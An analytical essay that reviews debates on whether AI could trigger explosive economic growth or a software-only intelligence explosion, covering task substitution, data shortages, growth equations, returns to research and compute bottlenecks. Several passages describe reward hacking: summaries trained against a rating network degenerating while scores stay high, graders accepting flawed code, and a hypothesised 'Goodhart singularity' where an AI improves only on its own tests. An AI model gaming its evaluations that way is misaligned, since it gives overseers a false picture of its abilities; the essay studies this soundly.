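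In 2005 Quiggin put the elasticity slightly above one. In late November 2026, in *The singularity and the knife-edge*, he found it a bit more plausible that AI would transform coding and mathematics but not most other activities. He linked to a chart on which spending on AI use had flattened. But if prices are falling and spending is flat, the elasticity is about one, so the chart would put AI on Quiggin's knife-edge rather than safely below it. A few months of spending data are also weak evidence about demand from agents that can do jobs today's agents cannot.

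### Ways around a slow step

Businesses often eliminate a slow step instead of speeding it up. Digital photography, one of the activities in Quiggin's review, eliminated the wait for a laboratory to develop film. Jones and Tonetti allow for this by letting new procedures replace old ones within a task, as tractors with satellite navigation replaced the ox and plough.

Workers can also move to the tasks that are holding back output. Suppose the elasticity is 0.5 and machines take over half of all tasks, doing them in unlimited quantities. If the displaced workers don't move to the remaining tasks, output at most doubles. If they do move and are equally good at the work, each remaining task has twice the labour and output can rise to four times its original level. But there are limits to how much moving workers can help. A software engineer needs time to retrain as an electrician, and in Korinek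 and colleagues' extreme scenario nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Extra workers can also clear a backlog of samples more easily than they can shorten a twelve-week trial.

Even where a ceiling holds, the economy can rise towards it very fast. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) examine whether AI could speed up growth about tenfold and consider nine counterarguments, including production bottlenecks. They reply that Baumol-type bottlenecks usually still allow a large one-off gain, which would look like explosive growth if it arrived quickly. A doubling of output adds about 1.4% a year to growth if it is spread over fifty years, but 15% a year if it happens in five, after which the boost ends. Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario is growth of this kind.

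Each round of automation also raises the ceiling on output by more than the last. At an elasticity of 0.5, and ignoring the movement of workers, output can rise tenfold if a tenth of the economy remains unautomated and a hundredfold if a hundredth does. Automating the last few tasks therefore raises the ceiling more than automating all the others combined. For Jones, this is why the large gains come late. Someone who expects AI to learn every task within a few years can use the same arithmetic to argue for a sudden jump.

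If machines do all the work, the ceiling disappears. Human labour is a bottleneck because the supply of workers can't be increased on demand, whereas machines can make more machines. Doubling the machines then doubles output, and part of that output becomes still more machines. Ideas raise output further, because any number of factories can use the same design. AEI's *Transformative growth with AI is likely, explosive growth is science fiction* quotes Jones's conclusion that replacing all labour in both production and research gives increasing returns, meaning that doubling the inputs more than doubles the output, so growth speeds up. Erdil and Besiroglu's case for explosive growth also starts from an AI workforce that can expand like capital.

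Full automation removes only the human bottlenecks. Robots still have to wait for concrete to set, and land and ores stay scarce. For some services, such as a live concert or the company of a nurse, the customer may be paying for the person. Automated research teams may also duplicate each other's discoveries, as Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*.

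### Which assumption decides?

*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) describes a debate in which one prominent economist expects AI to add less than 2% to American GDP over ten years, while others find world growth above 30% a year plausible. Much of that gap comes from the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* presents a model in which automating 8% of tasks doubles the long-run growth rate and automating 13% makes growth explosive. These thresholds are so low because the model sets the elasticity at one, so the tasks left to people put no ceiling on output. With an elasticity below one, the tasks that only people can do would limit what the same AI workers could add, and the extra growth would trail off.

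Nobody has measured this elasticity well. Jones and Tonetti cite an estimate of 0.4 to 0.5, but it is for capital and labour as a whole rather than for individual tasks. Korinek and colleagues' value of 0.5 goes back to a study of three broad groups of occupations, and they acknowledge that other estimates lie above one. All of these figures come from economies where inputs changed modestly and each machine could do only a few things, so they may be a poor guide to a thousandfold increase in thinking. They could be too low, because general-purpose AI might replace people in tasks where no earlier machine could, or too high, because extra thinking might run out of uses faster than the formula predicts.

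The elasticity matters only while some essential task stays slow. If AI and robots can eventually do everything, a low elasticity only delays explosive growth, as in Jones and Tonetti's fast case, but if even one essential task cannot be automated, a low elasticity caps output no matter how good AI becomes at the others. The outcome therefore depends first on how completely machines can take over the essential tasks, and then on how soon. Erdil and Besiroglu consider explosive growth plausible if AI can broadly replace human labour, but they think confidence is unwarranted because regulation, physical bottlenecks and the speed of automation remain open questions.

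These models are mainly relevant to the claim that the physical world slows AI's effects on the economy. An economy has a long list of weak links, from house-building to child care, and AI would have to deal with nearly all of them before growth exploded. An AI company trying to improve its next model has a much shorter list. Korinek and colleagues say that their model leaves out some of the feedback between research and automation and cannot generate a singularity, so the tiny effect on discovery that it predicts is probably a lower bound. A forecast of 2.5% growth in 2075 is therefore compatible with a software-only explosion, provided the resulting AI still could not do, or was not allowed to do, some of the work that everything else depends on.

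## Can agents become generally capable without practising on real-world problems?

An AI company could automate its own research without first automating house-building or child care. Many people who expect superintelligence soon, including Aschenbrenner, think everything else would then follow quickly. In *Automating AI Research*, Jack Clark (2026) writes that if AI takes over AI research from end to end, "we will cross a Rubicon into a nearly-impossible-to-forecast future".

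In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Tom Reed (2026) accepts that AI may take over AI research and that superintelligence is possible, but he doubts that automating AI research would quickly lead to superintelligence. He thinks AI geniuses in a data centre, largely cut off from the economy, would not work out how to cure Alzheimer's disease or manage a Fortune 500 company, because nobody gets good at solving problems without problems to practise on. If he is right, the need for real-world practice would slow AI's progress in other fields even if it hardly slowed AI research, and a software-only intelligence explosion would produce something much narrower than superintelligence.

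### Practice and the records it needs

Reed infers from AI's uneven abilities that it gets good at whatever it gets to practise, rather than drawing on a single general intelligence that grows over time. AI could outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam when it was nowhere near able to practise law, and it could still lose repeatedly at noughts and crosses. The way companies now add skills fits this view, since they use reinforcement learning in training environments, which are artificial workplaces for agents. Mechanize, a start-up that builds these environments, says that each one takes one engineer a week and addresses a single failure of a leading model. Reed asks whether people expect to reach the singularity by solving one week-long problem after another.

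Automated researchers might do that week's work in an hour, so the labour is a weak obstacle. A lack of information is a bigger one, because whoever builds the environment has to know what the task involves and what counts as doing it well. Reed believes AI companies lack this information for most tasks.

Programming is the big exception, because programs are made of text. A public repository on GitHub, a website for sharing code, contains the work itself, often with a history of every change, so a network that learns to predict this text is learning to program. The public record of negotiation consists mostly of memoirs, advice and news reports, from which a network learns to write about negotiation. Reed compares this to training a chess program on chess commentary instead of games. He finds that Claude writes compellingly about the card game Dominion but isn't much good at playing it.

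Science has a similar gap. *The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier* describes published papers as the end product of designing experiments, investigating failures and arguing with colleagues, little of which reaches the web. Mathematicians do much more of their work in text, which makes it easier to generate extra training data for mathematics.

Code and negotiation differ less than Reed suggests. People conduct many negotiations by email, and those emails are the work itself, as code is in programming. But they sit on private servers, rarely with a record of how well the deal turned out. So some of the missing records exist, and AI companies lack only permission to use them. Reed thinks the owners of such data have far more power than they realise.

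The usual reply is that today's AI learns very wastefully, and that a better method could learn as much from a small fraction of the data. Reed answers that no method can learn from data that don't exist. He imagines how AI programming would have developed without the internet, guesses that people would have had to work tens of billions of hours to make up for the missing data, and claims that most other tasks are in that position now.

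People rarely start a new task without useful experience. A new diplomat has haggled over rent, calmed angry relatives and read some history, and can draw on all of it in a first negotiation. How much relevant data an AI has depends partly on how well its learning method can use experience from loosely related tasks. A better method might therefore help even when nobody has recorded the exact task.

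### Why simulations may not be enough

AI researchers could also try to replace the missing practice with simulated customers, negotiators or battlefields. Reed expects this to fail, first because of Goodhart's law: when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. In an example Jesse Hoogland gives, researchers trained a model to write summaries that a second network, trained to predict human ratings, would score highly. The summaries improved at first, but with too much training they became close to gibberish, and human ratings fell while the network's scores stayed high.

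An AI company cut off from the world would have the same trouble with every skill it could not check directly. Reed asks how a future Claude 8 would know that it had made Claude 9 better at becoming president of the United States if it could see only the score on a become-president test. Even in programming, he reports, software maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on a well-known benchmark. He calls the likely result a Goodhart singularity, in which an isolated AI gets better at its own tests and appears to approach superintelligence, but the gains don't carry over to the outside world.

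Reed's other objection comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that the knowledge an economy depends on is scattered among millions of people and that no central planner could collect it. Reed notes that Ludwig von Mises made the point earlier. In Reed's version, some of the information doesn't exist until people act. Nobody has a record of how many customers will buy a new product at a given price, since the customers themselves may not know until they see it. A simulator can't include reactions that nobody has had yet. Reed has had a similar experience with the board game Twilight Imperium. He spends weeks planning his strategy, but his opponents make the plan useless within minutes of the start of a twelve-hour game.

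Hayek's point is a good objection to the claim that an AI could predict which product will sell, but a weaker one to the claim that an AI could be better than people at finding out. Human entrepreneurs can't simulate the market either, and superintelligence only requires doing better than the best of them. Experienced founders rely instead on judgement about which products to try and when to give up, though Reed would say that this too comes from practice. Hayek's argument also applies only to tasks that depend on other people's choices. For other tasks, such as predicting whether a bridge will stand or a protein will bind, the only question is how accurate the simulation is.

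### Bradley and the earlier Patel

Reed credits earlier versions of his view to Herbie Bradley and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. On Twitter, Bradley warned people not to "model AI labs as a black box separate from the world", as if AI could improve inside them with no outside help. He also suggested that the economy's tasks may change as AI takes some of them over. If so, last year's records would be a poor guide to the next job worth automating, and companies would have to stay in the market to find out what that job is.

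Bradley also distinguishes three kinds of data shortage. A company may need more data of the kind it already has, better examples of the same skills, or examples of skills its data don't cover. Reed's argument is mainly about the third kind. If the web contains no examples of a skill, scraping more of it or filtering it better can't supply them.

Patel used to expect a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion", in which AI would become much more capable through work across the economy. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) found it odd that AI companies were paying for environments that taught models to use a web browser or build a financial model in Excel. He argued that this was a waste of money if models would soon learn on the job as people do, and that if they wouldn't, AI that could do everything people do was not imminent.

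By June 2026, Patel had estimated how much more data models need than people do. *The data black hole at the center of AI* estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million words or pieces of words before adulthood, while a leading model trains on tens to hundreds of trillions, at least 50,000 times as many. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, but self-driving companies have needed at least a thousand times more data, even counting the teenager's sixteen years of looking at the world. The later stages of training are no more efficient, since each new skill takes at least hundreds of human experts to write examples and grade answers.

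Bigger networks learn more from each example, but Patel shows that this can't close the gap. Researchers often describe a model's prediction error with the formula

error = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the size of the network, D is the amount of training data, and E is the error that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. A and B are constants. DeepMind's 2022 experiments with a model called Chinchilla put α at about 0.34 and β at about 0.28. When a developer balances size and data to get the most from a fixed amount of computing, the size term is β/α, or about 0.82, times the data term. An infinitely large network would have no size term, so the data term could grow by a factor of 1.82 without raising the error. The amount of data could then fall by a factor of 1.82^(1/0.28), which is about 8.5. Patel calls it roughly ten, and he puts the human advantage at somewhere between thousands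 and millions.

People must therefore learn in some way that current networks don't, and AI companies would have to discover it or find a substitute. According to Patel, the companies planned to automate AI research first and then have the automated researchers work on the problem. He left open whether AI that learns so much less efficiently than people could solve it.

### Mathematics as a preview

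Five months later, Patel thought it could. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030. Progress in mathematics did much to change his mind. In 2023, models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025, AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school pupils. In 2026, OpenAI's agents took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a million-dollar prize.

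Because computers can check proofs, agents working on mathematics can try enormous numbers of approaches, combine ideas from distant fields and keep whatever works. Patel argues that AI research is similar, because researchers can test whether a new training method produces a better model from the same computing, and a company can use the method without knowing why it works. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic has told him that researchers could have invented the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, two years before they did in 2017. Many of them already knew about attention, the mechanism it is built on. If researchers overlook such combinations, an agent that has read everything and doesn't tire might find the next one.

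Toby Ord objects that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up profound new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem without being able to do either. He also thinks the limitation matters less in AI research, because AI companies want methods that work, while mathematicians want to understand things. For example, OpenAI's models disproved a conjecture about how many pairs among n points can be exactly one unit apart. Patel thinks such a result matters to mathematicians mainly if it leads to new theory, whereas an equivalent result in AI research would be valuable in itself.

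This answer is reasonable for small improvements to existing methods. It is less convincing for a new way of learning, which the data gap may require, because people may take a long time to recognise the value of a new idea. When Patel interviewed Grant Sanderson, who makes the mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown, they discussed how it can take a century to verify a conceptual breakthrough in mathematics. A company can test a new learning method much sooner, but the first version of a good method may do worse than a polished version of the old one.

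Success in mathematics is also weak evidence, by itself, of success in fields where answers are hard to check. *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation* gives the checkability of proofs as a reason to expect AI to surpass people in mathematics well before it can do most other jobs. Patel's analogy supports fast progress in AI research, or at least in its well-specified parts, but he needs a further argument to extend that conclusion to every other field.

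### Who chooses the measure?

Cindy Wu wrote to Patel on X that "climbing a metric involves defining it". Wu said that most of the work of building a generally capable AI is turning vague concepts into goals it can pursue without cheating. That work requires data and environments that themselves depend on good judgement, and mistakes are hard to fix later.

Patel (2026) answers in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that good measures of general progress already exist. The main one is prediction error on text the model did not see in training. His other measures are how fast an AI masters an unfamiliar video game, how many open mathematical problems it can solve, and whether an AI that has read only what people knew in 1700 could work out general relativity.

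The general relativity test shows how hard it is to choose a measure. Einstein built on nineteenth-century research into electricity and light, so an AI limited to the knowledge of 1700 would lack observations he relied on. Its failure might show only that it lacked evidence, and Reed says evidence is missing in most fields.

Prediction error is a much better candidate. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each piece of text that came next. It is hard to cheat on when the test text stays secret, and it has kept working while models have outgrown many benchmarks. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examine figures that OpenAI published for 13 of its models. The error fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. But the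 result depends on the test text, and OpenAI chose its own code. The figures therefore show that its models are getting much better at predicting code, the one kind of text that Reed already considers the exception.

Prediction error also doesn't capture much of what companies do after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3. Their prediction errors were about the same, but GPT-4o scored 127 for overall capability and o3 scored 149, a difference due largely to reinforcement learning. A company would have to test what the models can do to see most of that improvement, and Wu's question applies to each of those tests.

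Patel also argues that a good learning method works in many fields, so improvements show up on many tests at once. Researchers developed the transformer for translation, and it also worked for predicting text and generating images. They first developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming problems, and these models also proved useful elsewhere. This is a strong reply to the worry about a single bad test, because a fault in one test matters less if a dozen unrelated ones agree. It helps less if all the tests share a fault, for example because each has a clear score and gives its result within an hour.

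### What six years of training data show

Even with the right measures, an AI needs a source of training data. Patel argues, based on his own experiment, that better data have come mostly from machine-learning researchers with no expertise in any other field. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took a public recipe for building a model and a public collection of training text from each year between 2019 and 2025. They trained small models on combinations of the two and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. By 2025, better data had cut the computing needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better models by a factor of 3.7.

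The 2019 collection contained only web pages with enough upvotes on the discussion site Reddit. The 2025 collections drew on scrapes of the whole internet, and some used a trained filter to predict which pages would improve a model. It seems AI could take over this work, since an automated researcher can try a new filter, train a small model and check whether the model improves.

Patel later said that the improvement came mainly from better filtering and better synthetic data, meaning training material that AI generates. The study supports him on filtering, but he and Han write that they did not investigate synthetic data. They also warn that careful filtering may matter less for large models, which have room for a lot of mediocre text. Their measure, they add, undervalues model changes that made much larger training runs possible.

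More important for the dispute with Reed, a filter can only select from what people have already written. It can find the best pages about negotiation in a scrape of the web, but it can't add negotiations that nobody wrote about. Reed had drawn the opposite conclusion from much the same finding. He argued that if most of the gains came from better data, then learning methods that need less data have a weak record. The study also covers only pretraining. By Patel's own account in June, companies were spending billions of dollars a year on lawyers, consultants and other experts to provide examples for the later stages, so outside expertise was still important.

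This also weakens Patel's claim that automated research could produce as much progress in one year as separated GPT-3 from GPT-6. He is right that GPT-6 is better than GPT-3 at practically everything, although it still can't edit his videos despite being able to solve famous mathematical problems. But part of that progress came from data that companies collected from the outside world, and automating the researchers would not by itself make such data available faster.

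### Learning on the job

The best reply to Reed accepts that AI companies will lack data for most jobs. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) distinguishes between a trained network and the method that trained it. A network that has learned only chess can't play Go, but the AlphaZero method can learn either game. Similarly, a physicist can't work as a doctor without further training, although the same kind of brain can learn both subjects. Automated researchers would therefore need to find a method that learns a new job from as little experience as a person needs, and then let it learn, rather than produce a system that already knew every job.

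Researchers call this ability continual learning. Reed doubts that anyone could perfect it in isolation, because comparing two learning methods requires a realistic and varied set of problems to try them on. He points out that evolution had such a set. Forethought replies that evolution shaped human learning for life on the savannah, and people then used it for string theory. An AI company could also deliberately test whether a method transfers, by developing it on programming and mathematics, trying it on the online game World of Warcraft, specialised accounting software and government computer systems, and keeping only what worked on those too.

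Both sides cite evolution, but it supports Reed a little better. Human learning evolved in a physical world full of rivals and incomplete information, and people later applied it to tidy symbols on paper. Forethought expects transfer in the other direction, from digital tasks with clear scores to messy work among people and machines. The transformer is a better example of that kind of transfer, since it was first used for text and now controls robots, although the robots still need a lot of their own training data.

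Nathan Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, doubts that automated research will find such a method soon. He expects AI to become superhuman within a few years at the engineering needed to train models on huge numbers of chips, which will make experiments much easier. But he does not think this will make the models "dramatically different in nature". If he is right, a shortage of good ideas will become the main limit on research, and models will improve without learning the way people do.

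If companies do find a method that learns as well as a person, AI would mostly not need to be trained for each job in advance, as Patel pointed out in 2025. It would still have to practise on the job, and copies could share what each had learned. Forethought estimates that if 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their screens and wore cameras for four months, AI would have about 300 years of experience to learn from. Forethought expects AI to learn most work in competitive industries within a year of the software-only explosion. This would still be a form of deployment, but much faster than the long process Reed has in mind.

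How much an AI can learn from recordings of people at work depends on how soon the job shows its results. A call-centre worker finds out within minutes whether a customer is satisfied, so an AI could learn a great deal from 300 years of recorded calls. But four months of recording can't capture both a decision and consequences that appear five years later, however many people wear cameras. An AI learning to choose research directions, manage a large company or draft a treaty would see many decisions but few of their results. It could also learn from historical records, but these often leave out what the people involved knew and what other options they considered.

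The owners of the data would also have to agree. Companies that sell AI to businesses now promise never to train on their customers' data, because a customer's private knowledge may be its main advantage over competitors. Forethought suggests that AI companies could buy the data at a high price, or train a version that only the original company may use. The second option protects the customer, but copies in different companies couldn't share what they learn, so the AI would learn more slowly. Reed mentions that AI companies could instead build their own factories and record the workers, or take over one industry after another. The speed of learning would then depend on how fast they could build and run ordinary businesses.

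Reed's argument is much weaker for AI research itself. An AI company has full access to its own laboratory and can see exactly where its agents fail at the work, and Reed accepts that Anthropic benefits from being its own customer for coding. Even so, Forethought thinks missing data could delay the full automation of AI research, because there is plenty of recorded code but few records of good judgement about which experiments to run. It also expects two slowdowns after that. First, when automated researchers invent new techniques, they won't have millions of human-written explanations to learn from, as they did for the old ones. Second, once training data are as good as the best human work, AI has to create better examples by thinking longer, because filtering can no longer find them. Forethought hasn't measured the effect of these slowdowns, but it would be surprised if they made a software-only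 explosion take more than twice as long.

### What would favour each side

If an agent learned an unfamiliar job about as fast as a new employee, without anyone building a training environment for it, that would be strong evidence against Reed. Video games are an easier version of the same test. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the researcher Ege Erdil predicts that by next year AI will be able to beat any game on Steam, a large online shop, and that robots will do simple physical tasks such as folding laundry at about human speed. Beating the games would support Patel only if the AI learned each one within hours. If it needed thousands of human lifetimes of play, or had read a complete guide to every game, the result would fit Reed's view just as well.

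Reed would be right if AI took over most AI research and prediction error kept falling, but agents stayed poor at selling, managing and negotiating until developers had records of that work, and then improved one occupation at a time. Companies' spending on examples from experts would be an early sign. If new models learned on the job, developers should stop paying lawyers and consultants to teach them each skill. If that spending rises in every field the companies enter, they have probably not found a substitute for practice.

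An AI company could also test the disagreement directly. It could train two copies of a model in the same way, give one a year of customers' records from, say, purchasing negotiations, and put both to work in the same purchasing department. Forethought's argument implies that the copy without the records would catch up within weeks if it were a good enough learner. If it were still behind after a year, better learning methods would not have replaced the missing practice.

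## Will diminishing returns or scarce computing power stop AI research from feeding on itself?

Even if its agents needed no more practice, an AI company could fully automate its research and still not get an intelligence explosion. Diminishing returns might cancel out the gains from better researchers, or millions of AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting for chips to run their experiments.

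### The growth equation

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines better AI software as software that needs less computing to reach the same capability, so doubling the software's efficiency halves the computing needed. For example, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the training time needed to match the prediction error of GPT-2, a 2019 model, fell by a factor of 700 in seven years.

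Most models of a software-only explosion start from an equation that Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for technology in general:

Ȧ = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

Ȧ is the speed at which A rises, L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant for how productive each one is.

The exponent λ accounts for duplicated effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they make progress only about 1.4 times as fast, because some of them repeat each other's work or lose time coordinating.

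The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is zero, the same team improves A by the same percentage every year. If β is 0.5, the team's yearly percentage gain halves by the time A quadruples. Whenever β is above zero, steady progress with human researchers requires an ever larger team.

AI changes this because the researchers are themselves software. The amount of AI labour a company can run is its number of chips, C, times the efficiency of its software, so L = C · A. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

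Ȧ = δ · C^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

If the stock of chips is fixed, only the last factor changes, and the percentage growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, the percentage growth rate keeps rising, because each gain in efficiency adds more than enough research to offset the increasing difficulty of the problems. If λ is smaller, A still grows, but at a falling percentage rate.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord points out that this is a model of a labour explosion, since the company gets more AI researchers rather than more intelligent ones. He regards it as something of a lower bound, because the company could also have some of its researchers work on making AI more intelligent.

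### Two worked cases

Suppose δ and C are 1 and A starts at 1, so A initially grows at 100% per unit of time. If λ exceeds β by 0.2, the exponent on A is 1.2 and the solution is A = 1/(1 − 0.2t)^5, which reaches infinity at t = 5. If λ falls short of β by 0.2, the exponent is 0.8 and A = (1 + 0.2t)^5, which is 32 at t = 5.

| Exponent on A | t = 1 | t = 2.5 | t = 4 | t = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
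| 0.8 | 2.5 | 7.6 | 19 | 32 |
| 1.0 | 2.7 | 12 | 55 | 148 |
| 1.2 | 3.1 | 32 | 3,125 | infinite |

The first column shows that after one unit of time, the case that slows down has reached 2.5 and the case that explodes has reached 3.1. Real measurements of A are much less precise than these figures, so forecasters can hardly use early data to tell the two cases apart.

If A initially triples every year, one unit of time is about eleven months, and in the explosive case A reaches infinity after four and a half years. If automation first made research eight times as fast, A would reach infinity in about seven months. The equation also assumes that improvements compound continuously, but in reality each round takes time.

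Papers on this subject use the letter r for two different quantities. Ord uses it for the exponent 1 + λ − β. Others, including several from Forethought, use it for the ratio λ/β, which is the number of times A doubles in the long run for each doubling of research effort. Growth runs away when either number exceeds one, but the same exponent can go with different ratios. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.4, the exponent is 1.2 and the ratio is 1.5. With λ at 0.3 and β at 0.1, the exponent is still 1.2 but the ratio is 3. From here on, "the return to research" means the ratio.

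### How large is the return?

Ideas do get harder to find. Bloom, Jones and colleagues found in *Are ideas getting harder to find?* (2020) that doubling the density of computer chips took about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Over that period, research effort doubled about four times and chip density about twenty times, so the return was about five doublings of density for each doubling of effort. People often cite the finding as a reason to doubt an intelligence explosion, but it doesn't show a return below one. Denser chips did not themselves do the research, so the chip industry didn't explode.

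Estimates for software are lower and less certain. In a 2024 survey of methods, Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho estimated a return of about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish, whose development effort is unusually well recorded. That is slightly below the threshold of one needed for a runaway. Their estimates for some other kinds of software were above one, with wide margins of error.

Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden of Forethought turned such estimates into a forecast in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They assume that AI can already do all AI research, and draw three numbers at random from ranges they consider plausible. The initial speed-up from automation is between 2 and 32 times. The return to research starts between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. The distance to the best possible software is between 6 and 16 factors of ten. The return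 shrinks towards zero as software approaches that limit.

They estimate about a 60% chance of more than three years of AI progress in less than one year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten years of progress in that time. A year of progress here means a year at the recent pace, which came from both better software and more chips, so software would have to improve fast enough to make up for the lack of additional chips.

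This is a moderate forecast of a big acceleration, but probably not a leap from today's systems to the limits of physics within months. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that much of it rests on judgement. Nobody has observed fully automated AI research or knows how good software can get, and the median return of 1.2 is so close to one that a modest overestimate would mean progress slows rather than accelerates.

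Growth might also speed up for a while and then stall well before software reaches its limits, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most with improvements that are easy to check, such as making existing code run faster, and less with new network designs. If code already uses half of a chip's capacity, even the best possible code can run only twice as fast. Once AI has made these gains, progress depends on the parts of research where it helps less.

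### Is the loop already strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether today's AI helps researchers enough to keep progress accelerating without more people or chips, rather than assuming that AI has taken over the research. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number.

They begin by assuming a return of one, because both software efficiency and research effort have roughly tripled each year. Tripling efficiency adds about seven points to the index. To triple efficiency again just as quickly, the company needs three times the research effort, so the loop sustains itself only if those seven points triple what its researchers can do, which means about 15% more research per point.

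For the actual figure, they compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assume that AI added almost nothing to researchers' productivity at the start. By the end, Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. This gives a productivity gain of 9% per point, or a little under 60% of the strength needed.

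Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely too high. It is a self-assessment from a survey about another model, Mythos Preview, and making engineers faster speeds up only part of the research. But going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2, so they expect the gain per point to be rising, which makes a past average a poor guide to the next model.

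The result also depends heavily on the estimate of software progress. The tripling comes from a study that covers only pretraining and ends in 2024. Epoch AI has since estimated a tenfold yearly gain for training as a whole. With that number and everything else unchanged, the return to research is about 2.1, and the loop needs only about 7% per point, below the calculated 9%. The same method can therefore put AI research on either side of the threshold. But research effort may have more than tripled, which would lower the return. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used by coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

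### Naam's estimate

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam (2026) estimates a much weaker loop. He concludes that it would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. He combines the model from Cunningham and colleagues with capability scores, METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete, and data from OpenAI. He argues that real research is harder than the benchmarks suggest, that large gains in benchmark scores bring much smaller practical gains, and that keeping up the present pace takes exponentially more resources.

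In Cunningham and colleagues' version of the model, if the loop were five to ten times too weak, those 16 index points would have made research as a whole only 30 to 60% more productive, rather than four times as productive. That could be right, since engineers can greatly overestimate their own speed-up and much of research is waiting for experiments. But it is harder to reconcile with METR's finding, reported by AP (2026) in November, that Anthropic develops its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. More staff and chips must account for part of that increase.

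Naam also sees no sign of acceleration in the scores themselves. But whether progress appears to accelerate depends on the scale used, as Ord shows with chess. The Elo ratings of chess programs have risen roughly in a straight line. Elo is a logarithmic scale, on which every 100 extra points multiply a player's odds against a fixed opponent by about 1.8, so the same programs have improved exponentially when measured by their odds of winning. Capability scores have the same ambiguity. Cunningham and colleagues measure capability as the exponential of the Epoch index, and on that measure a straight line on the index is exponential growth.

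This objection does not affect the estimate of five to ten. The strength of the loop depends on how much extra research a given gain in software efficiency makes possible. Capability is an intermediate step between the two, so the scale used to measure it cancels out. The estimate's main weakness is that it extrapolates from a period when people still did much of the research. If productivity jumps when AI takes over the last few tasks, as the weak-link models imply, the loop could be far below the threshold a year before crossing it.

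Naam admits that he may be wrong and that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. He still expects AI to progress very fast by the standards of nearly any other technology. *Lossy self-improvement* (Lambert, 2026) likewise considers self-improvement real but doesn't predict a fast takeoff.

### More researchers, the same chips

Research effort, treated so far as a single quantity, consists of thinking and experiments. A software-only explosion would multiply the thinking while the supply of chips for experiments stayed fixed.

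Ege Erdil has doubted a software-only explosion largely because the usual estimates, as he argued in essays for Epoch AI in 2025, credit researchers with progress that growing computing power made possible. Staff at leading AI companies has been growing two- or threefold a year, and the world's stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold. Since the two grew together, we can't tell from the record what the researchers would have discovered with only the chips they had at the start.

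A rough calculation shows how much a shortage of chips could slow research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of training a leading model. If a company divides its budget sensibly, an input's share of spending is also its share of the effect, so 1% more researchers add about a third of a percent to research effort. Tripling the researchers without adding chips then multiplies research effort by only about 1.4. Without more chips, a return to research of one, which is just enough to sustain the loop, falls to about a third.

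That calculation holds for modest changes. For a hundredfold increase in researchers, the result depends heavily on the elasticity of substitution between researchers and chips. If researchers again have a weight of one third, the increase makes research only 1.5 times as fast at an elasticity of 0.5, 4.6 times as fast at an elasticity of one, and about 20 times as fast at 2.6.

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure this elasticity in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?* (2025). They collected data on staff, wages and computing at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. As computing got cheaper relative to researchers, the companies bought far more of it per researcher. Taken at face value, this implies an elasticity of about 2.6, which means that the companies could easily substitute between researchers and computing, and that a software-only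 explosion could happen despite a shortage of chips.

But the companies were also training much larger models, and useful experiments may need to grow with the models they are meant to improve. When Whitfill and Wu measured computing power relative to the largest training runs of the day, the elasticity was about zero, which would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra chips. Both results come from the same data, which cover only four companies. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive.

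### Can better software stretch the chips?

Whitfill and Wu's two results correspond to different views about how large an experiment has to be. Suppose a company's chips can run 100 experiments a month that are large enough to be useful, and its software then becomes three times as efficient. If an experiment only needs to produce a model as capable as before, each one takes a third of the computing and the company can run 300. Better software has increased researchers and experiments in the same proportion, so the fixed supply of chips doesn't make experiments scarce relative to researchers, and the return to research rises back to one in the calculation above.

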